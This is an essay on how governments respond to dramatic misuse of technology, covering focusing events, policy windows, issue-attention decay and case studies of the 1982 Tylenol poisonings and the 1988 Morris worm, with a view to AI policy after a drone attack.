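# How policy responds to dramatic misuse of technology, and what this means for AI measures after a drone attack

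## How events reach the policy agenda and why attention fades

Governments sometimes change the law within weeks of a shocking misuse of technology, but a comparable shock can also leave it almost unchanged. After hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon on September 11, 2001, the US Congress passed the USA Patriot Act, a package of criminal-law and intelligence powers, that autumn. After two students carried out a mass shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, Congress debated guns, video games and parenting, but it left gun control laws unchanged and its main response was to fund school security.

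Political scientists have studied this difference for half a century, though they have focused more often on disasters and accidents than on deliberate misuse. Much of the vocabulary comes from three Americans. Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described how public interest in a problem rises and then fades. John Kingdon (1984), in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, explained why some ideas become law at a particular moment after years of neglect. Thomas Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, asked why some events lead legislatures to act and others don't.

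### What counts as a focusing event

The term "focusing event" comes from Kingdon, who used it loosely to cover crises and disasters, but also symbols that suddenly catch on and policymakers' personal experiences. One of his examples was the CAT scanner, which came to symbolize the rising cost of high-tech medicine. Birkland wanted something he could count, so he kept only the disasters and crises. Under his 1997 definition, reproduced in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm, or reveals possible harm, to a definable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

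When the public learns of a problem at the same time as officials, officials lose the chance to settle it quietly among the people who usually handle it.

The definition also excludes many events that people commonly call focusing events. DeLeo and colleagues argue that Covid-19 does not qualify because experts had expected a pandemic, the virus spread over months, and the harm was not concentrated in one region. They concede the line is blurry, since the 2014 Ebola epidemic escalated fast enough to resemble a sudden disaster.

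Birkland calls such occurrences *potential* focusing events because nobody can predict how much attention one will draw. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) describes his theory as "entirely retrodictive", meaning that it can explain an event's influence only from what followed, which in his own work meant the next two years. Some patterns do help predict attention. An air crash gets more attention than a larger number of road deaths because the harm is concentrated in one place and moment. Two events close together have more effect than the sum of their separate effects, because the second can make what looked like a fluke seem like a trend. The letters containing anthrax that reached American offices within weeks of September 11 had this effect, although nobody could say whether the two attacks were connected.

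Birkland's definition does not depend on whether anyone intended the harm. He based it on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, where intent is rarely in question, but intent matters a great deal when choosing a remedy. In an accident, the people running the technology did not want the outcome, so a government can turn to design standards, inspection and liability, and can expect some cooperation from an industry that has also suffered. In a misuse event, someone deliberately used a technology to do harm. Often the device worked exactly as its makers built it, and a safety standard that protects careful users would not have prevented the harm. The plausible remedies are to keep the technology from certain people, detect them early, protect the targets and punish offenders. An act of war requires different measures, because domestic rules on sales or use will not restrain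 an enemy army, though defences, export controls and agreements between states might.

A government can do damage when it confuses preventing terrorism with responding to disasters. After September 11 the United States moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which helps states and cities cope with disasters, into the new Department of Homeland Security. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, points out that the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had gone reasonably well, so the attacks gave little reason to reorganise FEMA. FEMA had neither the power nor the expertise to prevent terrorism, and the agencies that had both, including the FBI and the CIA, stayed outside the department. In Birkland's account, the emphasis on terrorism then weakened the country's ability to deal with natural disasters. He allows that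 some tools help with both, such as building codes that take account of blast damage.

### Three streams and a policy window

Kingdon developed his account from interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He borrowed from an earlier theory of how organisations decide, the "garbage can" model of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, in which problems and solutions drift about independently and meet more or less by chance. Kingdon's version has three streams, which Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, summarises:

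- **Problems.** Conditions that people have come to see as something government should deal with. Statistics can bring a condition to notice, as can complaints about an existing programme, but Kingdon thought that these often need a push, and a focusing event is one kind of push.
- **Proposals.** Ideas that analysts, officials and advocates work on, often for years and often with no particular crisis in view. The ones that last tend to be technically workable and affordable.
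- **Politics.** Elections, the balance between parties, pressure from organised interests, and what elected officials take the national mood to be.

Problems, proposals and politics usually develop separately. A proposal can go unused because the people in office dislike it, even as the problem it addresses gets worse. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide, making change possible.

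A misuse event typically puts a problem at the top of the agenda. Within days, people with very different aims offer explanations of the event, each pointing to a remedy. Some of them are policy entrepreneurs, people or groups that work to attach a proposal to a problem when there is an opportunity to change policy. They argue that existing policy failed and that their measure would have prevented the event or made it less harmful. The measure has a chance of becoming law if it suits those in power and they can pass it before attention moves elsewhere.

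This sequence leaves little time to invent new measures, which makes ready-made ones valuable. These are proposals that their supporters have drafted and costed, and that decision-makers already know, before anything happens. Birkland's clearest example is the Patriot Act. The political right had wanted many, perhaps most, of its provisions for years, so the law could pass quickly because most of the work was already done. Something similar holds for accidents. Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation for fourteen years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. The spill broke the deadlock, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990.

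Later writers have found Kingdon's single window too simple. Signé reports a refinement by Nicole Herweg and colleagues, who separate an *agenda* window, in which a problem is matched with a proposal, from a *decision* window, in which the proposal still has to win enough party support and survive vetoes and bargaining. Øvald thinks even this assumes too much, and that the agenda window usually produces a commitment to act without a finished proposal. That fits a familiar pattern after attacks, in which ministers promise action before anyone has drafted a measure.

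Columbine got through the agenda window but then met the limits of the decision window. People blamed easy access to guns, violent entertainment, lax parents and thin school budgets. But the First Amendment bars Congress from tightly regulating what films and games contain, the federal government does not run schools, and the National Rifle Association had enough allies in Congress to block gun control. That left money and harsher penalties. DeLeo and colleagues give a somewhat different reason why school shootings in general have led to little policy change: on a bitterly contested issue, each side floods the debate with its own version of the problem to crowd out the other's. The two explanations are compatible but lead to different advice. Advocates who face a legal obstacle should pick a measure the legislature has power to pass, but if the obstacle is crowding, even a better-drafted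 measure may fail.

Research by Kristin O'Donovan, which DeLeo and colleagues cite, found that single events tend not to open policy windows, although Kingdon wrote that a disaster can "bowl over" everything else on the agenda. Windows open instead as experience with the same problem accumulates, including experience in neighbouring jurisdictions.

Who gets to define the problem is also unsettled, and some recent work on this question concerns AI. Signé describes a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media shaped the agenda of Congress only when people were discussing the economic side of AI. Discussion of its ethical implications had no such effect, even though policymakers were themselves paying more attention to ethics. Khanal and colleagues, whom Signé also cites, call the large technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can act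 in all three streams at once by drawing attention to some problems over others, presenting their platforms as the solution, and paying for lobbying and research. When an advocate brings a proposal after an AI-related event, these companies will also be trying to shape the response.

### Why attention fades

Kingdon's window closes. Downs had already given an account of why, in what he called the issue-attention cycle. His illustration was the environment, then at a peak of American concern, and he expected the concern to pass. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, list his five stages:

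1. **The pre-problem stage.** The problem exists and, in the paraphrase of the policy scholar Matthew Cahn, experts and advocates recognise it. The wider public does not yet.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Some crisis brings the problem to everyone's notice, and politicians express confidence that they can solve it.
3. **Realising the cost of significant progress.** People find out what a solution would require, in money and in things they would have to give up. Support softens.
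4. **Gradual decline of public interest.** Other issues take over.
5. **The post-problem stage.** The issue enters what Breeman, Timmermans and de Vries (2009), in *Political Attention to Environmental Issues*, quote Downs as calling a "prolonged limbo", with occasional returns of interest.

According to the theory, attention can fade even if the problem has not got any smaller. This uncomfortable possibility is why people so often bring up the theory after attacks and disasters.

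Only some issues go through the cycle. Downs named three conditions that make an issue likely to fade (set out by Simonpoli, 2023, on a London School of Economics blog). First, most people do not suffer from the problem, so nothing in their daily life reminds them of it. Second, the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem is not, or is no longer, intrinsically exciting, so it does not hold people's attention.

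Misuse of technology fits these conditions well. Hijackings and poisonings frighten many people, but very few are ever victims of one. The technologies involved are mostly ones that many people use for ordinary purposes and that companies make money from selling, so any serious restriction affects users who have done nothing wrong. An attack does create excitement at first, because it has a villain and usually pictures, but excitement is also the condition that changes soonest unless someone attacks again.

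Both sides in a policy fight can use the cycle. Birkland's 2019 paper describes the period after an event as a contest over timing. Groups that want change try to act during alarmed discovery, while groups that prefer the status quo try to slow the process until the drawbacks of change become clear. The second group only needs to defend the status quo while memories of the event fade. After school shootings, the National Rifle Association and its allies have objected to acting quickly, saying that it is wrong to exploit a tragedy and unwise to legislate in an emotional state. The Patriot Act suggests that the second objection has some merit, whatever the motive of those who make it.

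Peters and Hogwood observe that Downs didn't make clear whether governments act before or after the public discovers the costs. If they act after, or never, the surge of public interest may have no lasting effect. If they act before, they will already have created agencies and programmes with budgets, staff and clients, which remain when the public loses interest. Breeman and colleagues similarly argue that Downs may have underestimated how far institutions persist, and tests of the cycle on American and Dutch data give this criticism some support. So a law doesn't necessarily weaken when public interest fades, and whether governments act before the public discovers the costs may matter more than how long that interest lasts.

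### Power without learning

An event shifts the balance towards groups that want change. One reason, which Birkland takes from Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, is that more attention to a problem usually means more *negative* attention, which weakens the control that a small circle of officials and interests normally has over a policy area. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, for example, environmental groups appeared before congressional committees much more often than before and named particular spills, while oil industry representatives appeared less often and spoke of oil spills in general.

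After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the nuclear industry was much readier to testify. The reactor had partly melted down, but there was no visible damage and by all accounts nobody had died, so the industry could present the accident as proof that its layers of safety equipment worked. Opinion on nuclear power was also already polarised. According to Birkland, the accident had less concrete results than the Alaskan spill. Baumgartner and Jones found that the civilian nuclear option was, for practical purposes, dead by 1974, five years before the accident that is popularly believed to have killed the American nuclear industry. Harm that people can see in a photograph helps reformers in a way that a narrowly avoided catastrophe may not.

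Reformers can gain power after a disaster without anyone working out what went wrong. In *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, Birkland sorts official responses into five patterns. In one, policy changes abruptly with little or no effort to learn; his main example is the Patriot Act. In another, an investigation states the obvious or hides officials' mistakes, as he thinks the White House report on Hurricane Katrina did. In a third, there is an investigation and a policy change, but the two have little to do with each other. For example, the Department of Homeland Security was created two days before the commission on the September 11 attacks. In a fourth, a careful investigation leads to no change, which has happened in aviation safety. The last pattern is the only one in which a thorough investigation produces a policy that follows from it. His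 example is the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, after which NASA required much closer inspection of heat shields.

The *Columbia* case was an accident in a single agency, with a physical cause that engineers could find. Misuse events are seldom so simple. The September 11 hijackers got weapons past airport checkpoints and then got through cockpit doors that did not lock, weaknesses that people in aviation had understood for years. Congress addressed both, but it also took up many other aviation-security ideas that were already in circulation, from better bomb detection to controls on airport staff. Birkland had once supposed that an event narrows debate to its real causes. By 2019 he considered this view mechanistic and at best incomplete, because September 11, the biggest event of his career, had widened the debate.

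In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland allows that governments can learn, and argues that awareness turns into policy under certain conditions: media attention, an issue that matters to a large part of the public, organised advocates, and existing ideas to draw on. None of these conditions requires finding out what caused the event, so all of them can be met and a government can still pass a measure that would not have prevented the attack. DeLeo and colleagues note that a new law after a disaster is not evidence of learning, and that many such laws just send more money to existing programmes.

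### Four outcomes to keep apart

Claims that an event "changed everything" or "changed nothing" usually conflate several outcomes. Signé separates getting onto the agenda, adoption and implementation, which can each fail in different ways. Downs's cycle, and the criticism of it, give a reason to add a fourth outcome, whether the rule survives after public attention fades.

| Outcome | What to look for | How a case can still fail here |
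| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | News coverage, hearings, bills introduced, speeches in the legislature | The event draws little notice, or notice passes before anyone has a proposal |
| Adoption of a rule | A legislature or agency formally approves a measure | Opponents block it, or the body in question lacks the power to act |
| Implementation | An agency writes the detailed regulation, pays for it and enforces it | The law exists on paper and nobody has to behave differently |
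| Survival of the rule | The rule remains in force, or a successor does the same job | Lawmakers repeal it, a court strikes it down, or it expires |

Outsiders most easily lose track of a law during implementation. Many statutes have little practical effect until an agency issues an implementing rule, which can take years. By then, the people who marched for the law have stopped following its progress, while the companies it affects remain involved.

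Survival can also be hard to judge. Peters and Hogwood distinguish between organisations that continue with the same task, those that a government abolishes, and those that it replaces with a successor aimed at similar problems. Replacement can look like failure even when the policy continues under another name. Expiry may have been planned too, since a sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Legislators in a hurry have good reason to include one, because it lets them review a measure they passed before they knew much. But the measure's supporters then have to win again, quite possibly in a year when few people are thinking about the attack.

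## How fast attention fades and what remains

Most people stop reading about an attack long before a legislature can respond to it. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (Igarashi, Okada and colleagues, 2022) tracked daily views of English Wikipedia articles on earthquakes, air accidents, mass murders, terrorist attacks and deaths of well-known people from July 2015 to June 2020, following each article for 300 days. In every category, views fell steeply at first and then much more slowly. The slower decline began about 10 or 11 days after the peak.

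Their explanation is that an article has two groups of readers. Views from people with a passing interest shrink by the same proportion every day, while views from people with a longer interest fall more and more slowly. For terrorist attacks, the first group's median daily decay rate was 0.43, so about a third of its remaining views disappear each day. The second group's views fall by only about half between day 10 and day 100.

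These figures describe only attacks that people noticed. The researchers dropped any article that had fewer than 1,000 views on its busiest day or that peaked five or more days after the event, which left 123 of 403 terrorist attacks. The two groups are inferred from the shape of the curve, and for terrorist attacks the formula fits only slightly better than the alternatives. But the timing is similar in quite different data. According to *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021), the burst of mentions that follows a famous person's death drops below that person's steady background level after 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter.

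### Competing news

The attention an event initially gets depends partly on luck. In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta, a month after Columbine. American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the US government gave the storm's victims no relief. About a year earlier, a similar storm had hit India on a quieter news day. The networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid.

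Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether this was a pattern, using 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The networks covered about a tenth of them, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance gave relief to about a fifth. Comparing covered with uncovered disasters would prove little, because worse disasters tend to get both more coverage and more aid. So they looked at how much other news there was, which has nothing to do with need.

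Eisensee and Strömberg found that a disaster during the Olympic Games was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. When an evening broadcast spent an extra 2.4 minutes on its top three stories, a disaster's chance of coverage fell by 4 points and its chance of relief by 3. They estimate that a disaster during the Olympics needs three times as many casualties as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. A disaster in the busiest news period needs six times as many as one in the quietest.

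Coverage matters more for some disasters than others. On average, it probably raises the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points. Some disasters, like the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake, would have received aid even without news coverage. For borderline cases, the estimated effect is nearly 70 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. The decision to give relief was also easy, because an ambassador could make it alone and, at the time, it released at most $25,000 before any further aid. A new law needs many more people to agree, so the study is better evidence that competing news can change a government's response than of how much it would change legislation.

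Researchers who study "media storms", sudden surges of coverage that last at least a week, also find that timing matters. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm* describes how Amber Boydstun and colleagues compared pairs of similar events where only one set off a storm. They attribute the difference to the drama of the event, the political and cultural setting (including similar recent news), and the space available on the news agenda. Storms are unusual, though. In Eisensee and Strömberg's data, 85 percent of the disasters that reached the evening news appeared there on only one day.

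Eisensee and Strömberg found that networks were more likely to cover a disaster if they had reported one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. They had looked for signs that a run of disasters wears audiences out, and over short periods they found the opposite. The result fits Birkland's view that two events close together reinforce each other.

Over longer periods, people may tire of dramatic events. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) reports a significant fall in public interest in hurricanes during and after the Covid-19 pandemic. It uses a year of Google search data for each of 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the pandemic. Its proposed explanation is "narrative numbing", the idea that a flood of information and misinformation, together with political polarisation, has made it harder for any event to hold people's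 attention or for advocates to explain what it means.

The fall in interest is easier to accept than the explanation for it. The comparison covers only six hurricanes per period, and hurricanes differ a lot in strength and where they land. Search habits may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the pandemic, and searches for a storm's name are weak evidence of whether officials acted. If numbing is real, however, advocates should be careful about using the response to an attack in 1995 or 2001 to predict how long people will pay attention now.

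### Attention to AI incidents

There seem to be no comparable measurements for AI incidents. The closest is the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which sorts media reports into 14 themes, such as cyberattacks and child safety, and finds that some themes' share of coverage is growing, some themes' share is shrinking, and other themes come and go. But a theme's share can fall while the number of reports about it rises, and a trend in a theme doesn't show how quickly people forgot any one incident.

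Counting reports about each incident in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers help to build, would be a more direct measure of attention, but it may be unreliable. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes one contributor who said they stopped looking for reports when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. A drop in the count may therefore reflect one volunteer's lack of interest or time. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) also warns that the recorded date can be days or months later than the incident itself, and uses search data to separate changes in risk from bursts of publicity.

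Attention may also take days to peak. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 language model on January 20, 2025, and specialists noticed immediately. As *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) recounts, mainstream attention peaked a week later, when DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US store and AI-related shares fell sharply. A product launch isn't a misuse event, but the delay matters for measurement because Igarashi and colleagues would have excluded an event that peaked so late.

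Some evidence suggests that reporters move on from whole types of incident. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, found that reports about robots fell markedly after 2018, while reports about self-driving cars kept growing. This is only suggestive, because it is a student paper based on the same incomplete database. Still, a drone attack may have to compete for attention with newer kinds of AI incident as well as with unrelated news.

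### When attention becomes legislation

Gun legislation is one way to track attention in legislatures as well as in the news. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 enacted laws from all fifty US states between 1990 and 2014. It compares states before and after a mass shooting with states that had not had one. Mass shootings are hard to predict from a state's economy or politics, which makes it more plausible that they caused any difference in legislation.

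A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in the state where it happened by about 15 percent over the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Mass shootings caused about 0.13 percent of American gun deaths, but each death in one prompted roughly as many bills as 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides, though that estimate is very imprecise. Shootings that got more news coverage were also followed by more bills. It's hard to say how much the coverage itself contributed, because shootings that kill more people get more coverage.

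In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a shooting. The researchers found no significant change in states with Democratic legislatures, and no significant overall effect on laws that tightened restrictions. After shootings with ten or more deaths, legislatures under both parties did pass more tightening laws, but that result comes from only 11 combinations of state and year.

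People who want stricter rules cannot assume that more attention helps them. After a shooting, some people may conclude that guns are too easy to get, and others that more people should carry one to defend themselves. After the 2018 shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School, Florida passed a law that allowed teachers to carry guns in schools. Luca and colleagues note that supporters of gun rights were better organised during their study period, and that gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association. Poliquin later told UCLA Anderson Review that this was changing, and expected campaigners for stricter laws to have specific policies ready whenever the issue made news.

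The researchers paid people to read summaries of the laws and label each one as tightening or loosening. These readers often disagreed, so the study's findings about direction rest on 37 percent of the enacted laws. The method also misses any effect that a shooting had on the whole country at once, which is a serious omission for the most notorious shootings.

Even so, the timing suggests that public attention doesn't have to last until a vote if legislators and organised groups keep working on the issue. The extra bills appeared even though legislatures often have to wait for their next session, when the initial surge of interest is long over.

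Attention may also fail to change people's views. Hurricane Helene killed more than 250 people in the south-eastern United States in 2024. A study described in the University of Gothenburg's *Climate attitudes unchanged before and after Hurricane Helene* (2026) found that the hurricane affected neither people's views on climate change nor their intention to vote for politicians who favour stricter climate policies. *Defocusing Disasters* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why a disaster could even slow policy. In its model, a climate disaster draws attention to the risk, but it also destroys output and forces the government to pay for reconstruction, which leaves less money for prevention. Most misuse events do too little economic damage for this effect to matter much, but a war can do enough.

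### Putting attention into records

Scholars of collective memory distinguish *communicative memory*, which people keep alive by talking, from *cultural memory*, which survives in texts, monuments and ceremonies. Igarashi and colleagues describe a model by Candia and colleagues (2019) that turns the distinction into an equation:

S(t) = N/(p + r − q) × [(p − q)e^(−(p+r)t) + r·e^(−qt)]

Here t is the time since the start and S(t) is the total attention at that time. *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity in inventors and physicists* (2020) defines the other symbols:

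- **N** is the total attention at the start, all of it communicative.
- **p** is the rate at which people forget what they know only from talk.
- **r** is the rate at which attention passes from talk into records.
- **q** is the rate at which people forget what is in the records.

The equation follows from two assumptions. Talk shrinks at rate p + r, because some of it is forgotten (at rate p) and some becomes records (at rate r). Records grow by r times the current amount of talk and shrink at rate q. Solving for talk and records and adding them gives S(t).

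As an invented example, suppose that p = 0.09, r = 0.01 and q = 0.001 per day. On day 30, the expression in square brackets is 0.089 × e^(−3) + 0.01 × e^(−0.03), or about 0.0141. Dividing this by p + r − q = 0.099 shows that 14 percent of the initial attention remains. The right-hand column below shows what happens if nothing passes into records.

| Day | Attention left with r = 0.01 | Attention left with r = 0 |
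| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 55% | 53% |
| 30 | 14% | 7% |
| 180 | 8% | practically 0% |

In the first week the two cases look almost the same. By day 180 people have stopped talking about either one, and all the remaining attention comes from records, most of them made in the first few weeks. More attention remains if people record more (a higher r) or keep talking for longer (a lower p), which gives them more time to make records. Either doubling r or halving p would leave about 15 percent on day 180.

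This is only an illustration. Candia and colleagues fitted the model to citations of scientific papers and patents, and to online attention to songs, films and athletes' biographies, not to policy events. Their data also covered years, and Igarashi and colleagues warn that such year-by-year dynamics don't carry over to daily ones. Treating a statute or an agency as a "record" is a further stretch, though if anything it understates the point, because an agency's staff keep working on the problem.

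### What government keeps doing

The best-known evidence on what remains comes from Peters and Hogwood, who tested Downs's idea on organisations. They used the US government's official manual to code every creation, abolition or replacement of a federal body between March 1933 and July 1982, a total of 2,071 events. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where they compared the periods before and after the peak (defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport), activity averaged 66 percent higher after the peak than before it.

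For defence and international affairs, which peaked in the 1940s, "before" in that figure means only 1933 to 1939, because the data begin in 1933. Education is one of the five, although its busiest decade by the paper's own count was the 1970s, which leaves no later decade to compare. Housing also peaked in the 1940s but is not one of the five. It averaged about 16 changes per decade afterwards, the same as in the 1930s.

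"Activity" also includes abolishing and replacing government bodies. The New Deal created many new bodies for commerce and labour, and 76 percent of the changes in that area in the 1940s were replacements. One reason Peters and Hogwood give is that officials who do a lot in a short time make mistakes and later have to build something better. The study therefore supports the claim that governments stay involved in a problem after its peak, but it doesn't show that the first agency or rule survives.

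They also compared their data with 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, government activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four, in the decade after. Government activity peaked first only in social welfare. This suggests that organisations respond to public opinion, but decades are a coarse measure. An agency that Congress created three weeks after a scare would look the same as one it created several years later.

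### Criticisms of Downs's cycle

Downs based his cycle on his own impression of American politics and didn't measure attention. He was also vague about which issues it covers. Peters and Hogwood note that he applied it to "most key domestic problems" in one place but wrote in another that "not all major social problems" go through it. His five stages have no set lengths, so almost any decline, whether over eleven days or a decade, can be made to fit.

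Some problems can't fade in the way Downs described. Peters and Hogwood observe that the Second World War was not going to disappear just because the public got tired of it. They expect issues that begin with a war or an energy crisis to follow a different course from issues like the environment. For misuse events, this suggests distinguishing a single attack, which people can forget, from a campaign of attacks that keeps reminding them.

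Attention can also settle at a higher level than before. Holt and Barkemeyer (2012) found that media coverage of climate change rose and fell in cycles, while coverage of sustainable development rose in steps and did not return to its earlier lows. DeLeo and colleagues draw a similar contrast between Downs and Birkland. In Birkland's theory, an event can change institutions and attitudes for the long term, as September 11 did with aviation security around the world. Downs also expected problems that had been through the cycle to get more attention afterwards than before their discovery, and his critics disagree with him mainly about how much more.

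A more basic objection is that interest may fall because policy has satisfied the public, whereas Downs attributed the fall to cost, boredom and competing issues. In Wlezien's (1995) "thermostatic" model of public opinion, people want more action when policy falls short of their wishes and less once government has provided it. Johnson and colleagues (2005) found signs of this in American states, where public concern about water pollution eased when policy came with a real improvement in the water. After an attack, page views and counts of news stories would fall in the same way whether people had given up on an unsolved problem or the government had done enough to satisfy them.

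## 1982 to 1995: poisoned medicine, a computer worm and nerve gas

A government can respond before public alarm fades if one agency has the power to act alone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had that power in the autumn of 1982, when seven people in the Chicago area died from cyanide that someone had put into capsules of Tylenol, a non-prescription painkiller. The FDA published a national packaging rule 36 days after it learned of the deaths.

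### The Tylenol poisonings

Most of the dates below come from the FDA commissioner's testimony to Congress and the text of the rule. Both are in a legislative file with a letter from Ziegler (1983), an Alaskan state senator, recommending a state law against tampering.

| Date | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| September 30, 1982 | The FDA warns the public, and the manufacturer recalls the first suspect batch |
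| October 4 | Cook County, which includes Chicago, requires sealed containers for all non-prescription drugs |
| October 5 | After a separate poisoning in California, the manufacturer withdraws Tylenol capsules nationwide |
| October 7 and 11 | A committee of industry experts works out which kinds of packaging would reveal tampering |
| October 14 | The manufacturers' trade association recommends a national standard |
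| October 15 | A House subcommittee holds a hearing |
| November 5 | The FDA publishes the rule |
| February 7, 1983 | Manufacturers must use the new packaging for capsules and other vulnerable products |
| May 5, 1983 | The requirement extends to tablets, and packages must carry a label describing the seal |
| October 13, 1983 | President Reagan signs a law against tampering |
| February 6, 1984 | Shops may no longer sell old stock without the new packaging |

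The FDA had no draft rule ready. Its commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, told the subcommittee that tampering had been too rare to justify an industry-wide measure. But the FDA didn't need a new law, because it could already set manufacturing standards for drugs, including their containers. In 1972 it had required seals on eye products, because shoppers were using them in the store and putting them back on the shelf. Manufacturers also knew how to make tamper-resistant packaging. *An Economic Study of the New Tamper-Resistant Packaging Regulation* (Hamm, 1983) traces it back to the early 1900s and notes that companies mostly used it to stop pilferage and to keep customers from switching caps to get a lower price. So a government can sometimes move quickly without a ready-made measure, if it has the legal authority and the technology works.

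The FDA also issued its final rule immediately and took comments afterwards. American agencies normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments first, but they can skip this step for good cause. The FDA argued that it had good cause because every widely reported tampering made another more likely.

Manufacturers wanted a national rule partly because local rules might have forced them to package the same product differently in each jurisdiction. Cook County had acted within days, Chicago was considering its own ordinance, and other places were likely to follow. The FDA's rule overrode any state or local packaging requirement that was not identical to it.

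They also had to win back their customers. According to HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* (2020), the nationwide recall covered products worth $100 million. Two days before the rule came out, Johnson & Johnson (1982), whose subsidiary made Tylenol, wrote to the health secretary that a uniform federal regulation was "necessary to restore consumer confidence". A company that seals its own bottles still can't easily persuade people that the other bottles in the shop are safe.

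The rule was cheap. The FDA expected it to affect about 2 billion packages a year at 1 to 2 cents each, or $20 million to $40 million a year, plus a one-time cost of $5 million to $10 million for new labels. It thought most manufacturers would have changed their packaging anyway. The trade association estimated 2 to 10 cents a package. Shoppers probably paid most of this. Hamm surveyed drug companies and packaging suppliers and found that drug prices had risen by noticeably more than the companies' costs per package. The survey was for a master's thesis, however, and relied on what companies chose to report.

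Few people opposed the rule itself. The Federal Register (1983) summarises about 100 comments on it. Eighteen, mainly from health professionals and consumer groups, expressed concern that elderly people wouldn't be able to open the packages. The FDA replied that a fragile paper seal can be easy to break and still show that someone has broken it. Other commenters wanted the rule to cover food or prescription drugs, but the FDA declined to extend it.

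Nobody has ever been convicted of the Chicago murders. This did not delay the rule, because the FDA needed to know where the tampering had happened, not who had done it. The poisoned capsules came from three production runs at factories in Pennsylvania and Texas, yet all the deaths occurred in one area within a few days. The FDA concluded that someone had tampered with the bottles after they left the factories, most likely in shops. A visible seal helps against such tampering, whoever the poisoner is and whatever their motive.

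The criminal law took longer to change, although hardly anyone opposed it. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983), Reagan said that federal jurisdiction over the Chicago case had been doubtful and that federal law treated product tampering only as a misdemeanour. Senator Strom Thurmond got a bill through the Senate soon after the deaths, but Congress attached it to a House bill that Reagan rejected in January 1983. According to the legislative history of Congress's *Federal Anti-Tampering Act* (1983), the Senate passed Thurmond's new bill on May 9 and the House passed an amended version on September 29. The law made life imprisonment the maximum penalty for tampering that causes death. In 1988 a court sentenced Stella Nickell under the law to two 90-year terms for poisoning her husband and a stranger with contaminated Excedrin, another painkiller.

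Both measures remain in force, the offence in the U.S. Code's *Title 18 Crimes and Criminal Procedure* and the packaging rule in a form the FDA has tightened twice. *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998) recounts that tampering with capsules killed three more people in 1986, and that in 1989 the FDA began to require two protective features on packages of unsealed capsules. In 1991 two people died from poisoned Sudafed, a decongestant, even though the package met the FDA's standards and showed conspicuous signs of tampering. The 1998 revision required manufacturers to seal the individual capsules. It also replaced the term "tamper-resistant" with "tamper-evident", a change that several commenters had requested in 1983 and the FDA had refused.

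Manufacturers had accepted a rule that let them go on selling the same products, but they were much less willing to give one up. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Tylenol in capsules after one of the 1986 deaths, but the trade association's chairman recalled in Pink Sheet's *PA Forestalled Congressionally Mandated Ad Warnings for Aspirin Products in Lobbying Effort* that the association had fought attempts to legislate against capsules. Packaging World reported that large manufacturers favoured the FDA's proposal to seal capsules, while small ones feared the cost.

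### The Morris worm

No agency had comparable power over the internet in 1988. The internet consisted of more than 500 separate networks, and each university or laboratory looked after the security of its own computers. On November 2, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and reportedly clogged up to 6,000 of about 60,000 computers. It did no permanent damage, but with a few changes it could have done a great deal.

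The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reviewed the response in *Computer Security* (1989). University experts removed the worm from most sites within two days, but they had trouble warning one another and distributing repairs because nobody was in charge of coordinating them.

One agency could fix this problem with its own money. Within weeks, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had created the internet's first network, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The Defense Department already funded the institute, so DARPA had a place to put the team and people to staff it. Taxpayers bore the cost through the defence budget. The team could only give advice, so there was little for anyone to oppose.

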